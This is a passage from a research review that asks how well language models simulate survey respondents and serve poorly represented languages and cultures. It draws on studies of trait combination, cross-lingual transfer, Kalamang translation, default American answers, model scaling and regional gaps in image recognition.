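| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.273 | 1.347 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.275 | 1.277 |

The comparison favours the fitted methods, because they used the answers of the people they were meant to match, while the models were mostly given only a description. But all six models did worse than even a fitted method that draws each answer independently, ignoring any link between a person's views on different subjects.

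Some of the gap comes from the models' wrong percentages on individual questions. Adjusting each model's answers to match the real percentages reduced the excess over 1 by roughly a third to a half. The rest must come from how the models combine answers into simulated people. Simulating more people narrowed the gap only slowly. With 10,000 simulated people for every 100 real ones, three of the models still scored between 1.09 and 1.13 on the values survey, while independent draws reached 1.00.

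The researchers distinguished two kinds of failure by measuring how far each simulated person was from the nearest real one. Llama, Gemma and Gemini produced people who were close to somebody real, but only to typical people, which left other real people without a match. On the election survey, the other three models produced some people unlike anyone in the real sample. An official using the first kind of simulation would miss unusual people, and one using the second kind might plan for people who do not exist.

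### Can models combine what they know about a person?

The third premise of the optimistic argument was that a life missing from the training data is a new combination of parts the model has already learned. Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested a simple form of this premise using 15 rounds of Pew's American panel from 2017 to 2021. They examined every group of at least 20 respondents who shared one, two or three traits. One such group was Black Republicans, who number only about thirty in a single round.

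They first asked whether a real group's opinions can be predicted by adding up the shifts associated with each of its traits. Suppose 40% of Americans support a policy, compared with 50% of Black Americans and 25% of Republicans. Being Black is then associated with 10 points more support and being Republican with 15 points less, so adding both shifts to the national figure predicts 35% support among Black Republicans. Predictions like this came very close to the real answers. This supports the optimist's view that the opinions of a rare group can be inferred from those of larger ones. The formula that forecast an election from Xbox players relied on a similar pattern.

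The models, however, did not add the shifts together, as Rennard and Xypolopoulos inferred from the models' errors. Suppose a model puts support 8 points too high for Black Americans and 5 points too low for Republicans. If it used both traits to simulate a Black Republican, the errors should partly cancel and leave its estimate about 3 points too high. If it ignored party, the estimate should be about 8 points too high. In 75% to 82% of cases, depending on the model, the error resembled that of a single trait more than the sum of the two.

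The better-fitting single trait will sometimes beat the sum by chance, so the researchers built artificial cases from GPT-4o-mini's own errors for comparison. A single trait fitted better than the sum in 40% of cases when the errors added up, and in 84% when only one trait counted. GPT-4o-mini's actual figure was 78%, much closer to the second. With three traits, the full sum fitted best in only 8% to 10% of cases, while about 67% would be expected from a model that combined all three.

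The models kept the trait with the larger real effect on opinion in only 53% to 58% of cases, when chance would give 50% to 52%. Race and religion had the strongest real effects, yet the models tended to drop them. GPT-4o-mini was especially likely to drop minority identities, such as Black, Hispanic, atheist or Jewish, and kept "White" more often than it should have. Two open models already gave race and religion too little weight before fine-tuning, so in those models the problem seems to come from pre-training.

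The models were often wrong about single traits, so dropping a trait matters less for accuracy than it otherwise would. On a question about job worries, GPT-4o-mini predicted exactly the same answers for Hispanic Americans as for the average American, though 23% of Hispanic Americans would have to change their answer to match the population. Adding up the model's predictions for single traits gave slightly worse results than asking it about the pair. Adding up the real survey figures for single traits gave an average error of about 6%, compared with 24% for the model.

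So for Americans answering multiple-choice questions, the evidence supports the parts of the premise about people well, but not the part about models. Even the successful predictions needed accurate figures for each trait, which came from surveying Black people and Republicans. There may be no such survey of people who keep their savings in cattle. Adding the shifts together might also give wrong predictions where people live very differently. For example, owing help to relatives could make someone more eager to sell if her wealth is in a bank account but less eager if it is in a shared herd.

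### Newer models and better prompts

Much of this evidence comes from old or small models. Wang and colleagues tested models from 2023, and none of the 2026 studies described here repeats their comparison with outsiders' imitations. It is unclear whether current models' answers still resemble those imitations more than members' own answers. Chuyao Wang tested recent but small models, and larger ones might make better use of a full profile.

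The other failures do appear in newer and larger models. Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, but on only two rounds of the panel. GPT-5.5's errors were about a third smaller than GPT-4o-mini's, but a single trait explained them just as often. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, GPT-5.4 estimated the average opinions of Singaporeans moderately well, but it understated how much they disagreed, and the correlations it produced between opinions bore little resemblance to the real ones. Kumagae and Kaneko also tested gpt-5.4 and gemini-3.1-pro on some of their groups. On the election survey, both models did very slightly better than independent draws, but worse than the fitted method that links answers in pairs.

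Crude prompts are a more promising explanation, since names and clearer scales both helped. Kumagae and Kaneko normally showed a model up to three of a simulated person's earlier answers. Showing all of them improved every model's results on both surveys, but never enough to match the best fitted method. But when Rennard and Xypolopoulos told models to use both traits, or to reason step by step, the models combined traits no better. In Özkan's survey tests, adding a life story to each profile lowered accuracy by 10 or 11 points, apparently because the model began to play a character.

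Fine-tuning has had mixed results. *Population Fidelity* fine-tuned six models on survey answers from Germany or Mexico. The models trained on Mexican answers moved closer to the average Mexican answer, but became no better at showing which groups of Mexicans think alike. More generally, the models in that study often showed differences between the wrong groups, with a median score of 0.06 on a scale where 1 means that the right groups differ and 0 means no match. Suh and colleagues had more success when they fine-tuned on the answers of separate groups instead of a national average. But when *Population Fidelity* tried that approach on one small model, the pattern of group differences remained the model's weakest point.

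### When a group average is enough

Some uses don't require simulated people to resemble real ones. A company that wants to find faults in a new app may only need a wide range of reactions, and it doesn't need to imitate a group to get them. Wang and colleagues found that models gave at least as wide a range when the prompt described a random character, with details such as a favourite meal and a pet cat, as when it named a race or gender.

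For other purposes, an approximate average is enough. A researcher choosing countries for a study might want a rough idea of where people trust the police least. Chuyao Wang accepts this use for subjects on which the model has done well when compared with real surveys, provided that no comparable country has survey data. The second condition matters because the main alternative to the model was an average of the country's neighbours, and some groups have no surveyed neighbours. A model may be the best source available for these groups, but nobody can check its estimates for them.

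An average is much less useful to someone who wants personal advice. If a model correctly estimates that 60% of herders in a region would be better off with some money in a bank, an official deciding whether to open a branch could use that figure. But a herder needs to know whether she is among the 60%, which may depend on details such as the four cows she lent to her cousin. Simulations have matched individuals more closely when researchers gave the model much more than a list of traits, such as an interview with the person.

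## What carries over from well-covered languages and cultures to others?

In most of the simulations described so far, researchers told a model in English whom to imitate. People who ask a model for help usually write in their own language and say little about where they live, so the model has to rely on what it learned from the languages and cultures that supplied most of its training text.

Only some of what a model learns from well-covered languages and cultures is useful everywhere. In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment*, Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025) contrast asking what share of the human body is water with asking for the emergency telephone number. The share of water is the same everywhere, so a model that learned it from English text should give the same answer in Korean. The emergency number depends on the country, and a model that tells a Korean speaker to dial 911 has also carried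 something over from English. Researchers call it transfer when training on one group, language or culture improves a model's performance on another, but the same training can spread wrong assumptions.

### Twelve examples from somewhere else

*Cross-Cultural Transfer of Commonsense Reasoning in LLMs* (Almheiri, Hossam and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a few examples from one culture improve a model's answers about another. The researchers used about 3,200 statements about customs in 13 Arab countries, each with one right ending and two wrong ones. In one Algerian item, a mother likes to make a dessert as a good omen after a success, and the model must choose whether she prepares date cookies, prepares drinks or kneads khfaf. The researchers gave four small models twelve examples from a single country, then tested them on all 13.

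The table shows results for Qwen2.5, a 2024 model, with the twelve examples in its prompt. In the multiple-choice test, the model picked one of the three endings. In the completion test, the researchers checked whether it gave the right ending a higher probability than the wrong ones.

| Source of the twelve examples | Multiple choice | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 51.7% | 32.9% |
| One Arab country (average of 13) | 69.3% | 35.8% |
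| Papua, Indonesia | 71.1% | 34.5% |
| Aceh, Indonesia | 69.1% | 34.2% |
| United States | 68.7% | 35.0% |

Examples from an Arab country raised the multiple-choice score by almost 18 points, but examples from Indonesia or the United States raised it about as much. American examples contain no facts about Algerian desserts, so the model most likely learned from them how to approach the task, and then applied what it already knew about Arab countries.

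The detailed results for Qwen2.5 also suggest this. Examples from a country raised that country's multiple-choice score by 17.9 points on average, and the other countries' scores by 17.6. Another model, Gemma-2, started at 34.6%, hardly better than guessing among three endings, and gained 22.8 points on average after fine-tuning on the twelve examples. Almheiri and colleagues suggest that the models developed a broader understanding of Arab culture, but that would not explain why American examples worked. They do point out that seven of the twelve American examples did not conflict with Arab values, which may have helped.

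Closeness mattered more in the completion test, where examples from a country raised its own score by 4.8 points on average and the other countries' scores by 2.7. Examples in the prompt also tended to help less when the countries' capitals were farther apart, though this relationship was weak. All these completion scores are close to the 33% that guessing would give, so they are weak evidence either way.

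Examples can also lower a model's accuracy. ALLaM, a model designed for Arabic, scored 69.9% on multiple choice without examples. Putting examples from one Arab country in its prompt lowered this by 14.9 points on average, while fine-tuning on the same examples made almost no difference. SILMA, another model for Arabic, started at 70.8% and gained about a point at most. So the large gains went to models that started with low scores, as you would expect if the examples mainly helped them use knowledge they already had.

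### Training in one language

Fine-tuning a model in English can change its behaviour in languages absent from the fine-tuning data. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained models to avoid toxic text using only English data. In mGPT, a small multilingual model, the probability of a toxic continuation fell from 46.8% to 3.9% across 17 languages. The method also worked on three other families of models. Earlier research, by contrast, had found that other kinds of safety training carried over poorly between languages.

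Li and colleagues could partly predict which languages the training would carry over to by measuring how well a model matched sentences with their translations. If an English insult and its Turkish translation produce similar activity inside the model, training it to avoid one should also make it avoid the other. This also suggests that English data would teach a model little about a remark that is offensive only because of a local custom.

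Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *MET*, studied which training languages improve a model's performance in other languages. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, to reason about moral dilemmas in one language at a time, and tested it in English, Spanish, Chinese, Korean, Hindi and Malay. Each dilemma came with a description of a character, whose values determined whether the right answer was yes, no or ambiguous.

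Korean and Hindi both put the verb at the end of the sentence, and training in either raised the score in the other by 2.1 points out of 100. Training in English, Spanish or Malay, which share an alphabet and a basic word order, also raised scores in the other two. Chinese and Korean cultures share a Confucian heritage, but training in Chinese raised the Korean score by only 0.8 points, and training in Korean lowered the Chinese score by 0.4. Lee and colleagues conclude that training carries over between similar languages but not between similar cultures.

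That conclusion rests on small differences between a few pairs of languages. The task may also have required little cultural knowledge. The description of the character determined the answer, so the model mainly needed to follow an argument in Korean rather than know how Koreans live. Cultural closeness could still help with questions about customs, as it seems to have helped slightly in the completion test on Arab countries.

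Training in Korean raised the Korean score by 9.8 points, far more than training in Hindi did. But training in English lowered the English score and training in Chinese lowered the Chinese score, while training in some other languages raised them. Lee and colleagues suspect that training in a single language can reinforce the biases that come with it.

### Can a description replace examples?

All these models had at least some earlier training in the languages researchers tested them on. For an unrepresented group, the only source may be an outsider's description. Researchers can use Kalamang, a Papuan language, to test how much a model can learn from such a description. Kalamang has "virtually no web presence", according to *Cartridges* (2025), but a linguist has written a 500-page grammar of it.

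Tanzer and colleagues gave language models this grammar in their prompts and asked them to translate between Kalamang and English. The models managed this to some extent, which suggested that a model could learn a language from a description of it. But the book also contains more than a thousand Kalamang sentences with translations, and the models might have learned from those instead.

In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) split the grammar book into its explanations and its examples, gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash, and had it translate 100 test sentences. The scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how much the translations overlap with correct ones in letter sequences and words.

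| What the prompt included | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| The book's explanations | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| A word list | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| The book's examples | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| The book's example sentences, the word list and 400 more sentences | 40.7 | 46.6 |
| The whole book, the word list and 400 more sentences | 43.7 | 46.1 |

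The examples make up less than a fifth of the book, but for translation into English they worked as well alone as the whole book. For translation into Kalamang, the whole book scored 3.6 points higher than the examples alone, which Aycock and colleagues attribute to vocabulary. Scores rose with the share of the test's words that appeared anywhere in the prompt, and the explanations added nothing measurable beyond the extra words they contained. That would also explain why the explanations alone helped, but no more than a plain word list.

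Adding the whole book lowered the score for translating English into Guarani, which was probably in the model's training data, from 26.6 to 22.2. Adding only the examples lowered it to 25.8. A description was more useful for tasks about grammar itself, but the gain was small. In labeling the parts of Kalamang words, the model got 45.4% right with the examples, 46.1% with an added summary of features such as word order, and 40.1% with the whole book.

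Stronger models can follow a grammatical description if it is short enough. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) reports tests of GPT-5 on artificial languages with grammars of 25 to nearly 10,000 rules. GPT-5 translated almost perfectly with the smallest grammars and shortest sentences, but its accuracy dropped sharply as the grammars grew. The researchers had given it the rules, so its difficulty was in applying them. *Reasoning over Grammar* (2026) also treats the use of grammatical descriptions as an unsolved problem, and proposes training models on worked solutions that apply the rules step by step.

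The Kalamang results may understate how well a model could advise the herder. A translator needs hundreds of words and many rules at once, and can't work out a missing word from a description of the grammar. Advice about selling cattle might depend on only one or two rules, such as one that a lender who demands a cow back loses her claim to help. A model could probably apply a rule like that from an anthropologist's description. It would have more trouble if the right advice depended on how customs about marriage, grazing and debt work together. In that case, accounts of how particular families had decided might help more than further explanation of the customs.

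### When shared answers replace local ones

Developers often try to make a model's internal activity more similar across languages, so that what it learns in one is available in the others. Han and colleagues compared four ways of doing this in Gemma 12B, a model from 2025. One fine-tunes the model on the same questions and answers in several languages. Another directly trains it to process a sentence and its translation similarly.

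The researchers then tested the model in Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic. One test covered academic and professional subjects, where the right answer is the same everywhere. The other covered everyday life in particular countries, but the researchers removed the countries' names from the questions, so the model had to infer the country from the language.

All four methods raised the average score on shared knowledge, by 0.3 to 2.3 points, but worsened answers to local questions about everyday life. One method, which trains the model to answer in the language of the question, gained 1.9 points on shared knowledge and lost 3.4 on local questions. The methods that gained most on shared knowledge tended to lose most on local questions.

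These losses probably have the same cause as some of the gains. Li and colleagues found that training carried over better where a model matched sentences with their translations. If the Korean and English questions about an emergency number also produce similar activity in the model, it becomes more likely to give the American answer in Korean. A training method that makes the model process the two languages more similarly doesn't distinguish the answers that should stay different. Carrying an answer over is right only when the same mechanism operates in both places.

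Han and colleagues call the loss "cultural erasure", but a model that scores lower on this test may still have the local facts and choose them less often. The researchers recovered part of the loss without giving the model any new text. They adjusted its internal activity at two stages of processing, one that mattered more for shared knowledge and one that mattered more for local answers. This improved both scores for every method, although some of the trade-off remained.

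### Local knowledge that models do not use

GPT-4o answers "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but correctly answers "green" if the question mentions Japan. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce a wider test of whether models apply the local knowledge they have.

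The researchers asked seven models questions in Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali, each with one American and one local answer to choose from. For instance, the choices for a common name "here" might be George and Sergey. They asked the questions with and without a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". The table shows how often Gemma 2 9B, a model from 2024, chose the local answer. The two right-hand columns come from an experiment on the model's internals.

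| | Language only | Country named | Adjusted using the same country | Adjusted using other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 56% | 91% | 70% | 68% |
| Russia | 55% | 86% | 74% | 69% |
| France | 60% | 90% | 67% | 64% |
| Bangladesh | 62% | 88% | 78% | 68% |

When only the language implied the country, Gemma chose the local answer not much more often than the 50% expected by chance. Without the country's name, it got wrong at least 39% of the questions about Turkey that it could answer with the name. The other models showed the same gap to varying degrees. Starting the prompt with a single word, such as the name of a local dish or currency, greatly reduced the gap in every model and language, and often closed most of it.

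In the internal experiment, Veselovsky and colleagues measured how the model's activity changed when a prompt named the country. They then added that change to its activity while it answered questions that did not name the country, which recovered part of the benefit of naming it. More surprisingly, adding the change still helped when they calculated it from only the other countries.

So a tendency to answer locally can carry over between cultures, even though the local facts cannot. In the herder's case, a model could learn from other groups to draw on relevant local knowledge, provided it has some. However, the adjustment might only have steered the model away from American answers, since every question offered one. The researchers saw a similar improvement when the options came from several countries, but they call their evidence for a general adjustment preliminary.

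Naming the country in the prompt also made the stories more alike. The researchers had five models write 30 stories from each of 24 prompts and measured how similar the stories were. The effect appeared in every model, though it was only slight in GPT-4o. A language model that compared the stories also judged them more stereotypical when the prompt named the country, but the researchers did not ask people from those countries to judge them. When the researchers adjusted Gemma internally instead, its stories were more varied and less stereotypical than when the prompt named the country.

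### Local facts in twelve languages

*Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) asked 32 models questions such as "What is the emergency phone number?" and "When does the tax year end?" without naming a country. The 44 questions came in twelve languages, and bilingual annotators supplied the correct answers for 49 places. Most of the models were from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro.

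In the eleven languages other than English, the models included the answer for the United States in 50% of responses on average. Some of these responses were correct because other countries may have the same rule. For example, the legal drinking age is 21 in both Indonesia and the United States. To allow for this, Mor-Lan and colleagues calculated how often the American answer would appear if models drew their answers evenly from the countries where people speak each language. The result was 26%, about half the actual rate.

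Many of these responses were still partly right. In 17.5% of all responses, a model gave a correct local answer and unnecessarily added the American one. In 8.7%, it chose the American answer, which was also correct in some countries that speak the language. For example, if someone asks for the emergency number in Spanish, 911 is correct in Mexico but not in Spain. The American answer completely replaced the local one in only 6.5% of responses. One model, asked in French when "the constitution" was signed, gave the date of the American Constitution.

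Fine-tuning models to follow instructions made American answers more common. The fine-tuned models listed more possible answers, and these tended to include the United States. Listing several countries is a sensible response to an unclear question, but it helps only people whose country is on the list. Among countries that share a language, the models favoured those with more speakers. Honduras, Bolivia, Haiti and Mali appeared less often than they should have. Fine-tuning did make representation more even among countries that share a language.

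Even when a question named the place, the models sometimes gave the American answer. Among models that answered more than 70% of these questions correctly, the more accurate ones had a larger share of American answers among their mistakes. So a default can override an explicit instruction, and naming the country does not always bring out what a model has learned.

### Default values and styles of writing

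A model's defaults are harder to notice on questions of value than on questions with right answers, such as emergency numbers and tax years. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) compared five models' answers to questions from international values surveys with those of people in many countries. When the prompt didn't name a country, the models' answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

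Naming a country usually moved the models' answers closer to that country's, but for 19% to 29% of countries and territories it didn't help or made the match worse. The researchers asked every question in English, and the models might have answered differently in other languages. They also warn that survey answers may not predict how a model treats people in ordinary conversations. A model might express Norwegian values in a questionnaire and still give a Kenyan user suitable advice, or express Kenyan values and give that user unsuitable advice.

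*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) measured how AI suggestions affect people's own writing. In the experiment, 118 Indian and American participants wrote about their cultural practices and values, some with suggestions from an AI model as they typed and others without help. The suggestions moved the Indians' writing towards Western styles. They also raised the Americans' productivity more, so the Indians had to put in more effort for a similar benefit.

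The Indian participants knew their own culture and could have rejected any suggestion, yet their writing still changed. This weakens the hope that users will draw on their knowledge of their own lives to correct a model's defaults. A herder would probably notice a false statement that she had no relatives, but she might not notice if a series of reasonable suggestions led her to describe her herd as a personal investment.

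### Missing knowledge and unused knowledge

A model that gives a wrong answer about someone's life may lack the relevant knowledge, or it may have it and fail to use it. Kalamang is an example of the first problem, since hardly any text in the language was available to learn from, and the orange pumpkin is an example of the second. Repeating the question with the country named helps distinguish the two. If the model then answers correctly, it had the knowledge. If it still answers wrongly, it may lack the knowledge, or its default may have been too strong.

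More text from a group can supply knowledge the model lacks. But if the model already has the knowledge and defaults to another answer, more text may change little. In that case, a word or two of context can help. Training on other groups can also help, which supports the optimistic argument. The fine-tuning experiments on American surveys also support it, since the models learned to use labels for education levels that were missing from the fine-tuning data.

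The kind of context matters, though. In survey simulations, nearly all of the effect of context came from naming a country, and personal details added little. Naming the herder's country might therefore lead a model to give advice that suits most people there, many of whom may have bank accounts. If she says that she keeps her savings in cattle, the model may draw on what it has learned about herders. But it might then wrongly assume that she lends animals to her relatives because it thinks all herders do, when she owns and controls all of hers.

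Someone has to know the right answer to tell whether a model lacks the knowledge or has it but doesn't use it. The annotators in these studies could look up a tax year or an emergency number. If nobody has recorded what happens when a herder claims a cow her cousin owes her, a developer can't tell whether the model's answer reflects local knowledge, a stereotype or a default from another culture.

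## Do larger models and datasets close the gap?

Many of the failures described so far came from small or old models, while the optimistic argument is about capable ones. If capable models can work out what their training data leaves out, errors about poorly covered groups should shrink as models improve. But newer models also learn from more text, including more text about those groups. If that extra text explains the improvement, the smaller errors give less support to the claim that models can infer what is missing.

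### A test of 45 models

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 datasets into one test of how well models predict people's answers to questions about opinions, personality, moral dilemmas and risky choices. The participants came from more than 130 countries. For each question, the researchers described a group to the model and asked what percentage of its members would choose each option. They tested 45 models, the best of which date from early 2025.

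They scored each prediction by its total variation distance from the real answers, which is the share of answers that would have to change to make the two distributions match.

score = 100 × (1 − model's distance / distance of an equal split)

If 80% of people say yes and 20% say no, an equal split is 30 points off. A model that predicts 62% yes is 18 points off, so it scores 100 × (1 − 18/30) = 40. A perfect model scores 100, and one that does no better than an equal split scores 0. This formula fails when people split evenly, because it divides by zero, so the researchers divide by the equal split's average distance across the dataset instead.

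The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8 and misplaced about 19% of answers on average. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. An equal split is also an easy baseline to beat, because it uses no information about people.

Larger models generally did better. The table shows the scores of three families of instruction-tuned models, meaning models fine-tuned to follow requests.

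| Family | Parameters, in billions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8 / 70 / 405 | −0.2 / 16.6 / 28.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 / 14 / 32 / 72 | 6.4 / 20.8 / 23.8 / 27.6 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 / 12 / 27 | −1.9 / 18.6 / 18.3 |

Hu and colleagues describe the trend as log-linear, meaning each tenfold increase in size adds about the same number of points. For Llama 3.1, it added 16 to 18. At that rate, a Llama model would have to be more than ten thousand times as large as the biggest one to reach 100. This calculation shouldn't be taken literally, since developers also improve models without enlarging them, but it suggests that increasing size alone would be a slow way to close the gap.

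Still, the three Llama models were trained on much the same text, so the larger ones must have learned more from it. This supports the optimist by showing that greater ability can partly make up for limited data, at least for the kinds of people surveys reach.

More reasoning made little difference, although the optimistic argument also seems to imply that it should help, since working out an unfamiliar life takes several steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 40.8 to 39.5 when it could reason at length, GPT-4.1's fell from 34.6 to 33.1 when it was prompted to think step by step, and two other models gained about a point or less. Hu and colleagues suspect that deliberation makes the simulated people too rational. The models may also have lacked relevant facts, which more reasoning would not supply.

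Comparisons with other tests support this. Across eight models, SimBench scores had a correlation of 0.939 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge and reasoning, but only 0.48 with scores on a test of advanced mathematics. So knowing a lot seems to matter more than being good at solving puzzles. But with only eight models, the figure for mathematics is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.9.

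Models also did worse on particular groups than on whole populations. They scored 9.9 points lower when predicting the answers of people grouped by how religious they were than when predicting the general population's answers to the same questions. The loss was about 5 points for political outlook and religious affiliation, and 1.2 points for gender. The researchers chose questions on which groups differed most, so the losses on ordinary questions are probably smaller.

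### Why instruction tuning helps with some questions and hurts with others

Thirteen of the models came in two versions, one only pre-trained and one also instruction-tuned. Hu and colleagues compared the two versions on questions where people mostly agreed and questions where they didn't. They measured disagreement by normalized entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when answers are spread evenly across the options.

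Instruction tuning raised scores by up to 40 points where people nearly all agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew, reaching zero at an entropy of about 0.8, which on a yes-or-no question is a split of roughly 76 to 24. On the most divided questions, instruction tuning made models worse.

The two stages of training reward different things. Pre-training penalizes a model for dropping minority answers, but in training on human feedback a model can earn the most reward by always giving the answer that raters like best. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the pre-trained model. In theory, the best compromise between reward and penalty is

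new odds = old odds × e^(reward difference / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a pre-trained model mentions a bank 70% of the time and cattle 30% of the time, the bank answer earns one more unit of reward, and β is 0.5. The odds in favour of the bank rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, so the model now mentions the bank about 95% of the time. If 95% of people use banks, this is an improvement. If 70% do, most of the cattle keepers have disappeared.

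Instruction tuning also helps models understand the question. Hu and colleagues estimated that this and other direct effects added 6.5 points on average, while the loss of variety took away 1.7. The comparison is imperfect because they took the pre-trained models' predictions from next-word probabilities but asked the tuned models to state percentages, which worked much better for those models.

### Are the models of 2026 better?

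Models have become far more capable since these tests, but that did not help much in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026), which compared six models with two national surveys in South Korea. Each model played the same 640 Koreans, described by a short life story as well as age, sex, education and region, and chose between two policies on each of eight questions. The study also checked 110 differences between groups, such as whether men or women were more in favour. Some of these comparisons were ties.

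| Model | Average error, in points | Differences in the right direction | In the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini (2025) | 30 | 29 | 69 |
| GPT-6-sol | 31 | 49 | 51 |
| GPT-6-luna | 31 | 34 | 64 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25 | 51 | 56 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 25 | 47 | 44 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 23 | 47 | 61 |

GPT-6-sol's answers were no closer to the survey results than those of GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from the year before. It predicted the direction of differences better, but only about as well as a coin toss would. Nearly all of the 640 Koreans it simulated preferred flexible working hours to higher parental-leave benefits, compared with 61% of real respondents.

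Poor coverage of Korea can't explain most of this error, because GPT-6-sol was also off by 33 points when Jang and colleagues ran a similar test with simulated Americans. A more likely cause is having a model play one person at a time, which exaggerated majorities in earlier studies. The researchers also turned off the models' reasoning, though SimBench's results suggest this may not have mattered.

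Newer models look much better when they predict a whole group's answers and start from a real figure. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, Imam (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 the national result for a survey question and asked how a particular group had answered. In 382 cases where the group differed from the national figure by more than sampling error would explain, the models got the direction of the difference right 79% to 83% of the time, counting an answer that repeated the national figure as half right. A statistical model based on how each group had typically differed from the national figure in earlier surveys scored 77%.

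Imam also tested a smaller model that he had fine-tuned on more than 12 million published results for European groups. It did about as well as the Claude models on opinion surveys like those in its training data. On new questions, its average error was 4.7 points, compared with 3.3 to 3.7 for the Claude models. General ability therefore mattered most on questions the specialized data didn't cover, as the optimist would expect. Imam founded the company that sells the fine-tuned model, so he had little reason to favor the Claude models. But all these groups live in countries with regular surveys and a great deal of published commentary on them.

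Models trained on specialized data still do better on other tasks. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model called Chiron on questionnaires, personal writing and the results of experiments. Given some of a person's answers or writing, Chiron predicted that person's other answers and choices with 50% accuracy on average, compared with 39% to 42% for leading general models.

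The difference was much larger for the effects of experiments, which psychologists often express in standard deviations. Chiron's average error was 0.22 standard deviations, and the general models' errors ranged from 1.25 to 3.9. General models make such large errors partly because their simulated people are too alike. If a message shifts opinion by a fifth of a standard deviation among real people, and the simulated people vary only a fifth as much, the same shift equals a full standard deviation among the simulated people.

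*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across 20 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 did especially well overall. General models were better at predicting a population's average response but understated how much people differed, while models trained on records of human behaviour kept more of that variety. Size can also matter less than the right training data. In *MIMESIS* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter model trained to imitate users scored 65.7 on a broad set of simulation tests, against 64.9 for Claude Opus 5, though the smaller model's developers ran the comparison themselves.

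So models seem to predict group averages better as they become more capable, but their predictions of the variety within a group improve mainly with data about real people. This is a problem for unrepresented groups, because developers have no such data about them.

### Photographs of ordinary homes

Researchers have studied the same question for longer in image recognition. A stove may be a steel cooker in one home and three stones around a fire in another, and a program trained only on images of steel cookers may not recognize the stones as a stove. Researchers can test this with photographs of household objects from many countries.

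*Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2023) tested nearly 100 image models on two such collections. Models that did better on standard tests also did better on the household photographs, but by a smaller margin. The gap in accuracy between the regions where models did best and worst was more than three times as large for the best models as for the weakest.

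The gap can widen even when every region benefits. If accuracy rises from 40% to 80% in Europe and from 35% to 65% in Africa, the gap grows from 5 points to 15. But a widening gap does count against the idea that general progress will close it. Representative data did narrow the gap. When Richards and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a model on a more representative set of photographs, the gap between regions fell by more than two thirds. The earlier layers had evidently learned features that were useful everywhere, and the model needed a modest number of examples to connect them to the right names.

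More data from the same skewed source can also help. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Xiao Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) trained models on up to 100 billion pairs of images and captions from the web. Going from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs improved scores little on many standard tests, which mostly show Western scenes, but more on tests of culturally diverse images. Performance in less common languages also improved.

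This makes sense if rare things need more data to reach a useful number of examples. If a kind of stove appears in one pair per 100 million, a dataset of 10 billion pairs contains about 100 examples and one of 100 billion contains about 1,000. A common object would already have millions in the smaller dataset. But a stove with no photos on the web has no examples in either.

The researchers also found that filtering the data for quality could reduce its cultural diversity. Developers often keep the pairs that an existing model scores as a good match, and that model may not recognize the three stones as a stove. A larger dataset can therefore have less coverage than its size suggests.

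### Facts that few people write down

Language models have the same difficulty with rare facts. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal et al., 2023) counted how many pre-training documents mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer. One model with 176 billion parameters answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were around ten thousand. Larger models did better, but the researchers estimated that a model would have to be impractically large to do well on the rarest facts through size alone. Giving the model a relevant document when it answered helped much more than making it larger.

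Those models are now old, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to think that part of the problem will remain. It considers facts that follow no pattern, such as people's birthdays, which a model can't deduce if it hasn't learned them. The share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training data gives a rough lower limit on how often a pre-trained model will get them wrong, because facts seen only once indicate how many others the data missed altogether. The limit doesn't apply to a model that admits it doesn't know. For other models, if 20% of the birthdays appear only once, the model should invent at least about 20% of its answers about birthdays.

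How much this applies to the herder depends on how many of the facts she needs are like birthdays. A capable model can infer that cattle in her district die in droughts without reading about the district, because cattle die in droughts everywhere. It might also infer that people without insurance companies find other ways to share risk, since this is true in many places. But it cannot infer whether a woman in her district keeps her claim to a cousin's help after calling in a loan, if neighbouring communities have different rules about this for reasons of local history. A larger model should be better at the first two inferences but not the third.

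### Do capable models arrive at the same picture of the world?

Some researchers expect capable models to become more alike because they are all learning about the same world. If so, skewed data may matter less as models improve, since even models trained on different data would become similar.

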